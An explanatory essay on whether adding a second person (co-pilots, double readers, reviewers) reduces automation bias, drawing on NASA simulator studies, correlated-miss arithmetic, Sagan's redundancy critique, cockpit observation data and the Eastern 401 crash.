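# Whether second crew members and double reading reduce automation bias

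## What automation bias is and what a second person is meant to add

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated aid's output instead of checking the other information available. The aid can be a cockpit warning system, software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, or a language model that drafts a document. These aids are usually right, but the bias causes harm when the aid is wrong and the user could have noticed. Organisations often respond to this risk by adding a second person, such as a co-pilot, a second radiologist, or another member of staff who checks the draft, in the hope that they will catch what the first person misses.

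Kathleen Mosier and colleagues introduced the term "automation bias" in a study of pilots in a simulated flight (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009, *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*). The bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a writer types "form" for "from" and sends the letter uncorrected because the spell-checker accepts both words. A commission error is following wrong automated advice although other available information contradicts it, as when a driver follows a navigation system's instruction to turn past a no-entry sign.

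Both errors are common in the laboratory. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, one of Mosier's collaborators, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the experimenters warned them that the aid could fail but the gauges never would. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong directives. They still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (about 89 against 84), so removing the aid would have been a poor way to prevent these errors.

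Alberdi and colleagues think laziness is too simple an explanation for automation bias. An aid tuned to catch more targets usually gives more false prompts too, and dealing with those leaves an operator less time to search everything else. Other operators know that the aid is unreliable but rely on it anyway to save their attention for other work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, conclude from a review of the studies that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, raise the same concern about AI systems that depend on a human overseer.

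Whether each person relies on the automation less when a colleague is present is a separate question from whether the pair lets fewer errors through. If someone working alone misses 20% of the aid's errors, but each member of a pair misses 40%, then each person checks much less well with a partner. Yet if their misses are unrelated, the pair lets through only 16%. If each member still misses 20% but both miss exactly the same errors, the pair does no better than one person. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that earlier experiments had each addressed only one of these questions. Skitka and colleagues counted the pair's errors without measuring how carefully each member checked, while later experimenters measured each member's checking without comparing the pair with a lone operator.

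### The arithmetic of a second check

Human redundancy means giving the same checking task to more than one person so that one can catch what the other misses. The idea comes from engineering. For example, a car with two separate brake circuits can stop with either one alone. Cymek and colleagues explain that if a component fails one time in ten, two working in parallel fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand. By the same reasoning, if each of two checkers misses 30% of errors, 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3) get past both.

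That multiplication needs independence: one reviewer's chance of missing an error must be the same whether or not the other has missed it. Without that condition the general formula is

P(both miss) = p₁·p₂ + r·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that each reviewer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. The formula just rearranges the definition of correlation, in which r is the covariance of the two misses divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the chance that both reviewers miss an error minus the product of their separate chances of missing it.

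With both miss rates at 30%, the square root is 0.21. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds 10.5 percentage points to the 9% of cases that two independent reviewers would both miss, so the pair misses 19.5%. The second reviewer catches 35% of what the first missed, compared with 70% if the two were independent. When r is 1, the pair misses 30%, the same as one reviewer alone.

Correlation between two reviewers' misses erodes the benefit of a second reviewer proportionally more when both are good. If two people each miss 1% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error about once in 10,000 errors. A correlation of just 0.1 raises that to about eleven. The very low joint miss rates that come from multiplying small probabilities are therefore the least trustworthy. The formula also assumes that a catch by either person is enough, as with the brakes. If a senior colleague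 dismisses a junior reviewer's objection, the error goes uncorrected even though the junior reviewer caught it.

### How two people come to miss the same error

The simplest reason two reviewers would make the same mistake is a shared cause, most obviously a wrong automated output that both of them see. If neither checks beyond that output, having a second reviewer makes little difference.

People who never communicate can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. The clearest proof comes from software, where engineers had hoped to gain reliability by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Two programs picked at random both fail on that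 input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. So the versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which almost never happens. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, also report that the assumption of independent failures has proved untenable.

The same result applies to reviewers. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and that any reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 30% overall. Two reviewers working separately would both miss about 15% of the errors, rather than the 9% expected if their misses were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 between their misses.

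An automated aid can create hard errors of this kind. Skitka's aided students missed about 41% of the events on which the aid was silent. Even if two such students missed them quite independently, both would miss about 17%, while a single student with no aid missed 3%. For that class of event, two people watching the aid would do worse than one person watching the gauges. (The comparison leaves out everything the aid got right, of course.)

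Differences between the reviewers help. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a generalisation of Eckhardt and Lee's model, shows that versions built by diverse methods fail together less often. In the extreme case, the errors one reviewer finds hard are the ones the other finds easy. With the same figures of 5% and 55%, the pair then misses under 3%, which is less than if they missed errors independently. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe joint failure, since its chance varies from input to input. Similarly, r here applies to one pair of reviewers and a particular mix of errors, and may change with a harder batch of work.

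Social loafing is putting less effort into a task because someone else shares responsibility for it. Cymek and colleagues argue that checking automation should invite loafing because one diligent person can usually do the whole job, which makes a second person's effort look superfluous. They found that people who believed a partner shared the monitoring cross-checked less. In the formula, a shared cause raises r, while loafing raises p₁ and p₂ and need not affect r unless both people slacken on the same cases.

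Skitka had some reason to expect the opposite effect. Psychologists have known since the late nineteenth century that the presence of others can improve performance, which they call social facilitation. In 1965 Robert Zajonc proposed that the presence of others strengthens whatever response is already dominant. Under this theory, a colleague should make people look harder at the gauges if that is their dominant response, but will make matters worse if their dominant response has become doing what the aid recommends. However, Skitka also cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

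Deference is moving one's judgement towards an opinion already seen, whether a colleague's or a machine's. Unlike loafing, it is compatible with conscientious reviewing, and it may even be reasonable, since the colleague is usually right. If both reviewers have the same miss rate, and the second copies the first's verdict in some share of cases and judges independently in the rest, then r in the formula equals the share copied. A reviewer who copies a colleague half the time therefore produces the correlation of 0.5 in the example above, and the pair misses 19.5%.

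People can defer to each other even when neither has stated a judgment. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* describes what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which people in an ambiguous situation check whether anyone else is worried and, finding that nobody is, conclude that nothing is wrong. Two people monitoring the same screen can reassure each other in this way without speaking.

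### Sagan's argument that more people can mean less safety

The best-known case against adding people is *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, by the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that more guards could raise the risk they were supposed to reduce, and described three ways this could happen.

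One problem with redundancy is the common-mode error, a fault that disables every component at once. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints passages in which Sagan illustrates this with jet engines. An extra engine may keep the aircraft flying when the rest fail, but it can also explode and destroy the others. Boeing weighed this tradeoff before choosing two engines for the 777. Adding a guard carries a similar risk, because the guard may be an insider working for the attackers. A reviewer is seldom so dangerous, but one who "corrects" a sound figure adds an error.

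Sagan's "social shirking" is social loafing under another name. Machine parts, Sagan observes, do not know that they have a backup, whereas people do. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply in the same journal, sets out the numbers behind the claim. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each guard added takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn considered it more plausible that each addition would leave everyone with 85% of their previous effectiveness. The two assumptions give these chances that at least one guard succeeds:

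| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

The collapse in the middle column is an artefact of subtraction, and Bunn notes that no public data showed how strong the effect was. The second row matters most here, because it shows that a pair beats one person even on Sagan's own assumption. Loafing has to be severe to cancel the gain from a second checker. If two people would each miss 30% alone and their misses are independent, each must miss about 55% when working together before the pair is no better than one of them alone. Less loafing is needed if their misses also correlate; at a correlation of 0.5, a rise to 42% is enough. Ghaffarzadegan found a similar pattern in a computer simulation of a guard force, where shirking made the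 system inefficient on its own and also worsened the effect of common-mode errors. The simulation builds in Sagan's hypotheses, so it can show what follows from them but not how real guards behave.

We cannot tell from a single accident whether reviewers missed a flaw because each relied on the others to check or because the flaw was hard to find. Don Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the flaw survived partly because so many people were checking. He may be right, but it may equally have been an error that each of them would have missed alone.

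Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which an organisation takes more risks because it feels protected. The booster joint that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had two rubber seals, one of them a backup. Managers at the manufacturer at first supported postponing the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold stiffened both seals. Sagan's reading of that night is contested (the sociologist Diane Vaughan blames the way NASA's rules had come to define acceptable risk), but the same mechanism could easily operate in an office. A manager who knows that two people check every document may allow less time for writing them. In the running example, where a pair misses 19.5% of errors and one person missed 30%, the benefit disappears if the number of incoming errors rises by a little over half, and measuring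 the reviewers' performance would not reveal this.

Other critics thought that Sagan had overstated the pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan reports an objection from George Apostolakis that an extra guard counts as a redundant component only if that guard could do the whole job alone. Likewise, a second reviewer counts as one only with the time, source material and expertise to perform the full check. Bunn adds that some safeguards require extra people, such as the rule that nobody handles a nuclear weapon alone.

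### How organisations arrange the second check

The two people may work side by side or in sequence. Pilots share a cockpit, see many of the same displays and talk to each other, so either can speak up at once, but one pilot's calm can also falsely reassure the other. Reviewers who work in sequence can each examine the task separately. However, both may make less effort, the first because someone will check later and the second because someone already has.

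When two people work in sequence, the organisation can choose what the second person sees. Medicine has the most developed vocabulary for this. In double reading, two readers judge the same medical image, usually with a procedure for settling disagreements. In breast screening, they decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. In a blinded second reading, the second reader decides without seeing the first reader's decision. Blinding prevents the second reader from deferring to the first, but it doesn't make a hard image easier to read or remove the influence of an algorithm's marks if both readers see them. A blinded reader who knows that a colleague is also reading the image can still make less effort.

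Then someone has to decide what happens when the two disagree. Arbitration means that a third reader or a panel decides those cases. The choice of rule matters more than one might expect, because reviewers raise false alarms as well as missing errors. Suppose that every reviewer misses 30% of errors, wrongly flags 10% of sound cases, and works independently of the others:

| Rule | Errors missed | Sound cases flagged |
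|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, either can flag | 9% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, both must flag | 51% | 1% |
| Two reviewers, a third decides disagreements | 22% | 3% |

The 9% figure applies only if either person's objection is final, and that rule nearly doubles the false alarms. If both must object, two people catch fewer errors than one. Arbitration causes far fewer false alarms than the first rule but loses much of the extra detection. The arbitrator sees only the cases on which the reviewers disagree, so arbitration can't catch an error when the same wrong output has misled both of them.

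## NASA's experiments with student pairs and airline crews

Until the late 1990s, psychologists had studied automation bias almost entirely in people working alone. Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center in California, then helped conduct two experiments with two-person crews, one with students at a desktop simulator and the other with professional pilots. Only the student experiment included people working alone, so it better shows what a second person adds.

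### The student experiment

Skitka's NASA report describes an experiment with 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. They used the same software as the 80 students in the earlier experiment. In one corner of the screen, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took constant attention. Another corner showed gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button before the gauge returned to normal. There was also a map, and the student had to press a button each time the aircraft passed a marked point. The last corner showed the automated aid's messages.

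Over four flights, each crew had six chances to make an omission error, when the aid failed to announce an event, and six to make a commission error, when it gave a wrong directive, such as reporting that a gauge was in the red when it was not. The experimenters gave the same warning about the aid as before, so a student who kept looking at the rest of the screen could have avoided all twelve errors.

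One student in each pair, chosen at random, was the pilot, who did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Students flying alone did everything the pilot did and had no multiplication problems.

The experiment also tested two cheaper remedies. The first was training, in three versions. Some crews learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and others learned that they must. The rest learned to verify every directive, and also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. The second remedy was a prompt. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with each directive.

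Crews, including students working alone, made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. Neither a second person nor the prompt made a statistically significant difference to either number. The journal article about the experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), describes teams and solo performers as equally likely to make either kind of error.

Teaching people about the errors did help. Crews with that training made 2.59 commission errors on average, a third fewer than the 3.84 made by crews told only that they could verify. Crews ordered to verify made 3.31. The report treats 2.59 as significantly lower than both other figures, but given the standard deviations it lists and about 32 crews in each group, the gap between 2.59 and 3.31 could easily be due to chance. The trained crews still obeyed 43% of the wrong directives.

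The training had no effect on omission errors, although it told crews to watch the gauges even when the aid was silent. One possible reason is that a wrong directive at least gives people an occasion to remember their training, whereas nothing marks the moment when the aid should have announced something and didn't. (The abstract of a 1998 conference paper on the experiment credits the training with reducing omission errors instead. The NASA report and the 2000 article agree that it reduced commission errors.)

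### What the null result excludes

An experiment with only a few crews could show no significant difference even if a second person helped a lot, so this result doesn't establish that pairs and individuals perform equally. To interpret it, we need to know how large a benefit the experiment could have missed.

The NASA report does not give separate averages for pairs and solo students, so this calculation uses the overall averages as the solo rates. An average of 1.85 omission errors out of six is a miss rate of 31%. If two students each miss 31% of events independently, both will miss the same event 9.5% of the time, or 0.57 times out of six. The same calculation for commission errors starts from a rate of 54% and gives 1.76 out of six.

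| | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average, out of six | 1.85 | 3.25 |
| Expected from an independent pair | 0.57 | 1.76 |
| Expected benefit of the second person | 1.28 | 1.49 |
| Smallest significant difference | about 0.7 | about 0.75 |

The last row comes from the spread of the results. Crews varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.81 for omission errors, and there were 48 crews of each size. The 95% margin on the difference between the two averages is therefore

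1.96 × 1.81 × √(1/48 + 1/48) ≈ 0.72

If the pairs had performed like two independent checkers, the experiment would have had about a 93% chance of detecting the benefit for omission errors and a 97% chance for commission errors, but it detected neither. It did detect a difference of 1.25 errors in the training comparison, which used smaller groups. This suggests that it should also have detected the benefit of a fully independent second check.

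The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Suppose a second person prevents half an omission error per session, a reduction of 27%. Many organisations would gladly pay for that improvement, but an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in four.

The overall averages mix the solo students with the pairs, so if the pairs did much better, the true solo rates must be higher than the table assumes. Correcting for this changes the expected benefits to about 1.5 omission errors and 1.4 commission errors, which doesn't change the conclusion. The lack of separate averages for pairs and solo students is a more serious limitation. If the two averages were identical, a true benefit above 0.7 errors would be unlikely. But if the pairs did better by just under the threshold for significance, the true benefit could be as high as 1.4, and full independence would still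 be possible. It is somewhat unlikely that this happened with both kinds of error.

The distribution of omission errors makes the result more surprising. About half of the crews (49%) made none, and fewer than 30% made three or more. For the overall average to reach 1.85, that minority must have missed nearly five of the six events on average. Students seem to have either watched the gauges throughout or relied on the aid to do it. If half of all students miss nothing, about three quarters of randomly formed pairs should include at least one such student, which should be enough for the pair to catch every event. Pairs should therefore have had perfect records much more often than students working alone, unless diligent students became less diligent with a partner or could not act on what they saw.

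If each member of a pair checked as carefully as a student alone, a benefit of only 0.7 errors would imply a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses, by the earlier formula for joint misses. Alternatively, their misses could have been unrelated, with each member missing 44% of the unannounced events instead of 31%. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because, as Cymek and colleagues point out, it did not measure what each person checked. Later experiments in Berlin measured this.

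Later authors have treated the result as more certain than it is. *Check the box!*, a 2023 paper about software that helps employers select job applicants, cites a flight-simulation study in which crews and single decision-makers were equally subject to automation bias, and concludes that team decision-making was not a suitable remedy. The data support only the narrower conclusion that putting a second student at the same screen gave much less protection than two independent checks would, and may have given none.

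### Why the co-pilots added so little

The way the experiment divided the work may be part of the explanation. A co-pilot who noticed an unannounced event had to stop doing the arithmetic and tell the pilot, who then had to press the button, all within ten seconds. Preventing a commission error was harder still, because a pilot who obeyed a wrong directive at once had made the error before the co-pilot could object. The co-pilots were therefore not redundant in the engineering sense, since none of them could do the whole job alone.

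Someone who reviews a document before it goes out has more time than the students had and can usually stop the document, so the experiment may understate what such a reviewer can do. But the experiment also made checking unusually easy, because the correct answer was on the same screen, could be read at a glance, and was known by the students to be always right. A reviewer who has to find and read the original sources has more reason to skip the check.

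The students' opinion of the aid does not explain their errors. In the earlier experiment with 80 students, those with the aid guessed on average that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They underestimated the aid but relied on it anyway. So reminding a second person that the software makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check for errors.

A better predictor was whether students felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility. Agreement that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" correlated with both omission errors (0.44) and commission errors (0.66). These figures come from a questionnaire that 39 students filled in afterwards, and some may have been explaining their own poor performance. Still, the figures fit a suggestion in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), which draws on an interview with Skitka, that people loaf when they share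 a task with a computer much as they do with human colleagues. This would apply even to the students flying alone, because they shared the task with the aid.

If students made less effort because they had the aid, that could explain why each made so many errors, but not why two students did no better than one. Either each student must also have made less effort because of the human partner, or both must have stopped looking at the same moments. The second explanation is quite plausible, since both relied on the same messages to know when to look.

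What a partner can do for someone who obeys a wrong directive also depends on whether that person has looked at the gauges. If not, the partner only needs to read them aloud, but someone who has looked and trusted the computer more has to be persuaded. To investigate this, Skitka's team asked 70 other students to imagine flying a twin-engine aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down under 18 combinations of computer reliability, gauge reliability and distance from the nearest airport. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), they averaged 0.01. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable.

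Skitka infers that people commit these errors mainly because they fail to look. If so, a second person could help, since only one partner needs to look. The inference is indirect, though, because the students had plenty of time and had already read what the gauges showed in the written scenario. Most students also leaned moderately towards either the computer or the gauges, and few were exactly neutral. Two students who lean different ways might catch more errors than two who lean the same way, but the researchers found no personality trait that reliably predicted which way a student would lean.

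Results were less encouraging in two further scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, where one source indicated that action was needed and the other implied that nothing was wrong. Students tended to favour the source that indicated a need for action, whether it was the computer or the gauges, especially if doing nothing might be dangerous. Someone in such a situation may look at the contrary evidence and still act on the alarm, and a partner would feel the same pressure to act.

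### Airline pilots alone with a false fire warning

In *Automation Bias*, a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly alone in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed or misled them. All the pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials.

Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire. Before flying, the pilots had been reminded that a real fire would show up on five other indicators, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

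So the pilots knew the right rule and did not apply it. The student crews likewise had orders to verify every directive and still obeyed more than half of the wrong ones. In both cases, more knowledge of the correct procedure would probably not have helped much. It is less clear how far the shutdowns reflect trust in automation. Pilots had to act if they believed the warning but not if they believed the normal readings, and ignoring a real fire could be fatal, so the preference for action that Skitka found in students may account for some of the shutdowns.

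Mosier and colleagues also tested whether holding pilots accountable would make them more careful. Imposing accountability made no significant difference, but pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other information, and they made fewer errors. This evidence is limited because the researchers looked for the pattern after the experiment, and pilots who are careful for other reasons may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. If feeling accountable does make pilots check more, sharing the job with a second pilot could weaken that feeling.

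When the pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" readings that they expected to accompany the event but that had never appeared. So when one person asks another whether they have checked something, the answer may be an honest but mistaken yes. Two colleagues with the same training and expectations might even confirm each other's false memory, although this experiment could not test that because the pilots flew alone. A log of what each person opened or measured would be better evidence than what they recall.

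### What the crew experiment could not show

Alongside the student experiment, NASA Ames ran one with crews of two professional pilots, which Mosier, Skitka and others published in 2001. According to Skitka, automation bias remained a problem for these crews too. This matters because professional pilots have far more experience of the task and of working together than students do, so student pairs are a poor model of an airline crew.

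However, the experiment had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it cannot show how many errors the second professional prevented, only that some remained. Saying that crews err about as often as lone pilots requires comparing them with the pilots in the 1998 study, which was a separate experiment.

The student data show how misleading that sort of comparison can be. In the earlier experiment, students alone with the aid made an average of 2.44 omission errors out of six. Assuming the solo students in the later experiment did the same, the average across all the later crews, half of which were pairs, should have been 2.44 if a second person added nothing and 1.72 if the members of each pair checked independently. The actual average was 1.85, which makes the second person look very useful.

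Commission errors lead to the opposite conclusion. The earlier students averaged 3.92 errors. The fairest comparison is with the later crews who had the ordinary training. By the same reasoning, those crews would average 3.92 if the second person added nothing and 3.24 if the two members checked independently. They actually averaged 3.84, so the second person seems to have made almost no difference.

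Both experiments used the same software and the same kind of participant, but the earlier one ran for eight flights instead of four, and tiredness alone might explain why its students missed more unannounced events. The two studies of pilots differed in crew size, but the effect of any differences in the scenarios, simulator or pilots would be hard to separate from the effect of crew size. The direct comparison between student pairs and solo students does not have this problem, so it deserves more weight despite its artificial task.

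The false fire warning raises another problem, which would remain even in a perfectly controlled experiment. If virtually every pilot makes an error alone, a similar second pilot will almost always make it too. If 95% of pilots would shut down the engine, both pilots would favour the shutdown in about 90% of crews, even if they judged independently and either could prevent it. Adding the second pilot would prevent only about one shutdown in twenty, and a third or fourth would do little more.

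For errors like that, changing the information shown to the crew may help more than adding another person. Aviation Today cites a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using traditional paper checklists. The article gives few details, so it's unclear whether both groups flew in pairs. Still, the threefold difference between types of equipment is far larger than any effect the student experiment found from adding a person, and most of the crews with automatic equipment made the error even though they had more than one pilot in the cockpit.

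## What the second pilot catches in airline flying

In the simulator experiments with student pairs and airline crews, the researchers made the automation fail at planned times. On real flights it fails so rarely that an observer in the cockpit could wait months to see a crew respond. Pilots depart from procedure more often, so observers have counted those departures and how often anyone corrects them. This is indirect evidence about automation bias, but it comes from crews on ordinary flights.

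### How two pilots divide the work

An airline crew consists of a captain, who has final responsibility for the flight, and a first officer, or co-pilot. On each flight, one of them is the pilot flying, who operates the controls or the autopilot. The other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the flight path, the aircraft's systems and the other pilot's actions. The captain and first officer usually swap these roles from one flight to the next (Becker, 2024, *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making*).

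When the autopilot is flying, the pilots mostly cross-check what they have told it to do and whether it does it. Suppose a controller clears the aircraft to a new altitude. One pilot dials the number into the autopilot's control panel and calls it out, and the other verifies it on a display. As the aircraft nears that altitude, the monitoring pilot calls "1,000 feet to go", ideally just before an automatic chime gives the same alert. Both then watch the aircraft level off. Checklists are similar in that one pilot reads out an item, the other inspects the switch and states its position, and the first looks too.

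### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes what happens to these checks in practice. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the spare cockpit seat on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure from written procedure, however small. He recorded 899 deviations, about 15 per flight. Someone corrected 18% of them. The other pilot made 63% of these corrections, and the pilot who had deviated or an outsider, such as an air traffic controller, made the rest. The other pilot therefore corrected about 11% of all deviations, or 1.7 per flight.

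That 11% is the share of deviations that were corrected, and the share detected must be higher. Berman could not tell whether a silent pilot had missed a deviation or had seen it and let it pass. In earlier simulator studies, pilots who did not speak up most often said they had noticed the error but thought it too minor to mention. Many of the deviations Berman recorded were minor too. On the 31 flights where he and Dismukes traced the consequences, 89% of deviations had no discernible effect. Other researchers, who probably recorded fewer trivial deviations, found that crews caught 36% of errors on real flights and 63% in a simulator. Berman also worked alone, so nobody could test how consistently he recorded what he saw.

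The differences between types of deviation tell us more than the average:

| Deviation | Observed | Corrected by anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Aircraft system wrongly configured | 62 | 32 (52%) |
| Callout late or missing | 211 | 12 (6%) |
| Required verification omitted | 113 | 1 (1%) |

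Crews were fairly good at catching errors in operating the automation, because a wrong setting stays visible on the autopilot panel and the aircraft soon starts to do the wrong thing. But a skipped check leaves no trace, so almost nobody noticed when the second person had stopped checking.

The "1,000 feet to go" call shows how a human check can depend on the automation it is meant to back up. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots omitted the call, or made it only after the automated chime, about a third of the time. This is usually harmless. But if someone has set the wrong altitude, the chime may not sound where it should, and a pilot who waits for it won't make the call either.

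Pilots can also share an expectation. In 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 missed that the switch controlling cabin pressure was in the wrong position, first while preparing the aircraft and again on two checklists. They then misread the warning and lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. All 121 people aboard died. Dismukes and Berman point out that a switch is almost always where it should be, so pilots can look straight at it and see the position they expect. Two pilots with the same experience are likely to make the same mistake, and repeating the check does little to help.

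Some failures had nothing to do with detection. Eleven of the 60 flights had an unstabilised approach, meaning that the aircraft was too fast, off its path or not properly set up for landing as it neared the ground. Eight crews continued when their airline's rules required them to abandon the landing, although all eight stabilised the aircraft before touchdown. The monitoring pilots omitted required callouts even though their instruments showed the problem.

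### The effect of rank

Monitoring captains corrected 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while monitoring first officers corrected only 12.1%. Dismukes and Berman could not say whether first officers noticed less or challenged less. An experiment by Behrend and Dehais (2020), which Becker describes, suggests that they challenged less. In the experiment, 62 airline pilots flew a simulated approach in a tailwind that required them to abandon it, and only about half did. Captains and first officers made similar decisions when flying, but captains were more likely to call off the landing when monitoring. If first officers had worse judgement, the gap should have appeared in both roles.

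Accident records are a poor guide to how often monitoring fails, because they leave out flights on which the second pilot caught the error. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 31 of 37 accidents that it attributed to crews. A high share is to be expected, since almost any accident that begins with one pilot's error also involves a colleague who did not stop it. It is more informative to compare accidents in which the captain was flying with those in which the first officer was, because both groups include only flights that ended in accidents.

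Becker compared how often the captain and the first officer were flying in accidents and incidents between 2000 and 2020. He could establish who was flying in 841 of 2,293 events, or 37%. The captain was flying in 71% of the 841, and in 80% of the 204 that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond repair. If captains and first officers each fly half the time, these worst accidents were four times as common when the first officer was monitoring as when the captain was.

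To test the assumption that captains fly half the time, Becker looked at 30 collisions with birds and other wildlife, which should happen regardless of who is flying. The captain was flying in 14 of them, but with so few cases, captains' true share of the flying could be anywhere from about 28% to 66%. On Berman's flights, the captain flew 37 times out of 60, or 62%, perhaps partly because captains take the controls in bad weather. If 62% is typical, the worst accidents were still about two and a half times as common with the captain flying, but some of that excess may come from harder flights instead of weaker monitoring.

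Captains also take over when things go wrong. Becker counted the captain as flying in 107 events where the captain had taken control from the first officer or both had moved the controls at once. Assigning all of those to the first officer reduces the captain's share from 71% to 58%, which is no higher than the captain's share of Berman's flights. So the imbalance across all events may have little to do with monitoring. The imbalance among the worst accidents is harder to attribute to other causes, and it fits the difference in correction rates that Berman observed.

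Becker also judged whether poor teamwork had contributed to each event, for example when one pilot could have stopped the other's error but did not. Among the worst accidents, the captain was flying in 82% of those with poor teamwork and 57% of those without it. However, the group without poor teamwork included only 21 accidents, and Becker found no such difference among less serious events.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

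On the night of December 29, 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. The captain broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and told the first officer to engage the autopilot. Both pilots then turned their attention to the light. The captain sent the flight engineer, the third member of the crew, into a compartment below the cockpit to look at the wheel. An airline maintenance specialist who was riding in the cockpit later went down to help.

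The nose wheel was down, but its indicator light had burned out. Someone, probably the captain, pushed against the control column hard enough to disengage altitude hold, the autopilot function that keeps the aircraft level. The descent was too gentle to feel. A chime sounded when the aircraft had strayed 250 feet from its selected altitude, but nobody responded. The first officer noticed something was wrong with the altitude only seconds before the aircraft hit the Everglades, killing 101 of the 176 people aboard.

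Several people made this omission error at once, mainly because of a shared cause. The same faulty light had occupied all of them, and the captain had given nobody the sole job of watching the instruments. The error was easy to catch, since each pilot had an altimeter and either would probably have noticed the descent on a quiet flight. There is little sign that anyone deferred to a colleague's judgement about the altitude. Each pilot may also have assumed that the other was watching, which would be a form of loafing, but this cannot be determined from the cockpit recording. In either case, a fifth person working on the light would not have helped, but assigning one of the four to the instruments might have saved the aircraft.

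The person best placed to help was an air traffic controller, who saw an altitude reading of 900 feet and asked the crew how things were coming along, without mentioning the altitude. The crew thought the question was about the landing gear. The controller had some reason to doubt the reading, because radar displays of the time often showed false readings for a moment.

### Whether one pilot is enough

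EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is considering whether to let one pilot fly a large airliner alone during the cruise while the other rests. EU rules require two pilots at the controls of any commercial passenger jet and of any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats. In the version that EASA's contractors studied, the pilot flying would have no second pilot cross-checking them for up to two and a half hours at a time.

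According to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*, Airbus and Dassault proposed limiting solo flying to the cruise and to pilots who meet higher health and experience standards. The resting pilot could sleep properly instead of napping in the cockpit, and airlines could operate some long flights with two pilots instead of three or four. Supporters also point to better equipment. AviTrader (2023) names the Airbus A350 as suitable because its safety systems exceed the minimum standard.

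Pilots' unions oppose reducing crews. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the UN's aviation agency that automation can support two pilots but cannot make up for the absence of one. The ITF, a federation of transport unions, calls reduced crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" in its campaign *Safety Starts With 2*. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, the unions in jobs and the manufacturers in aircraft sales, so their confidence is weak evidence without data.

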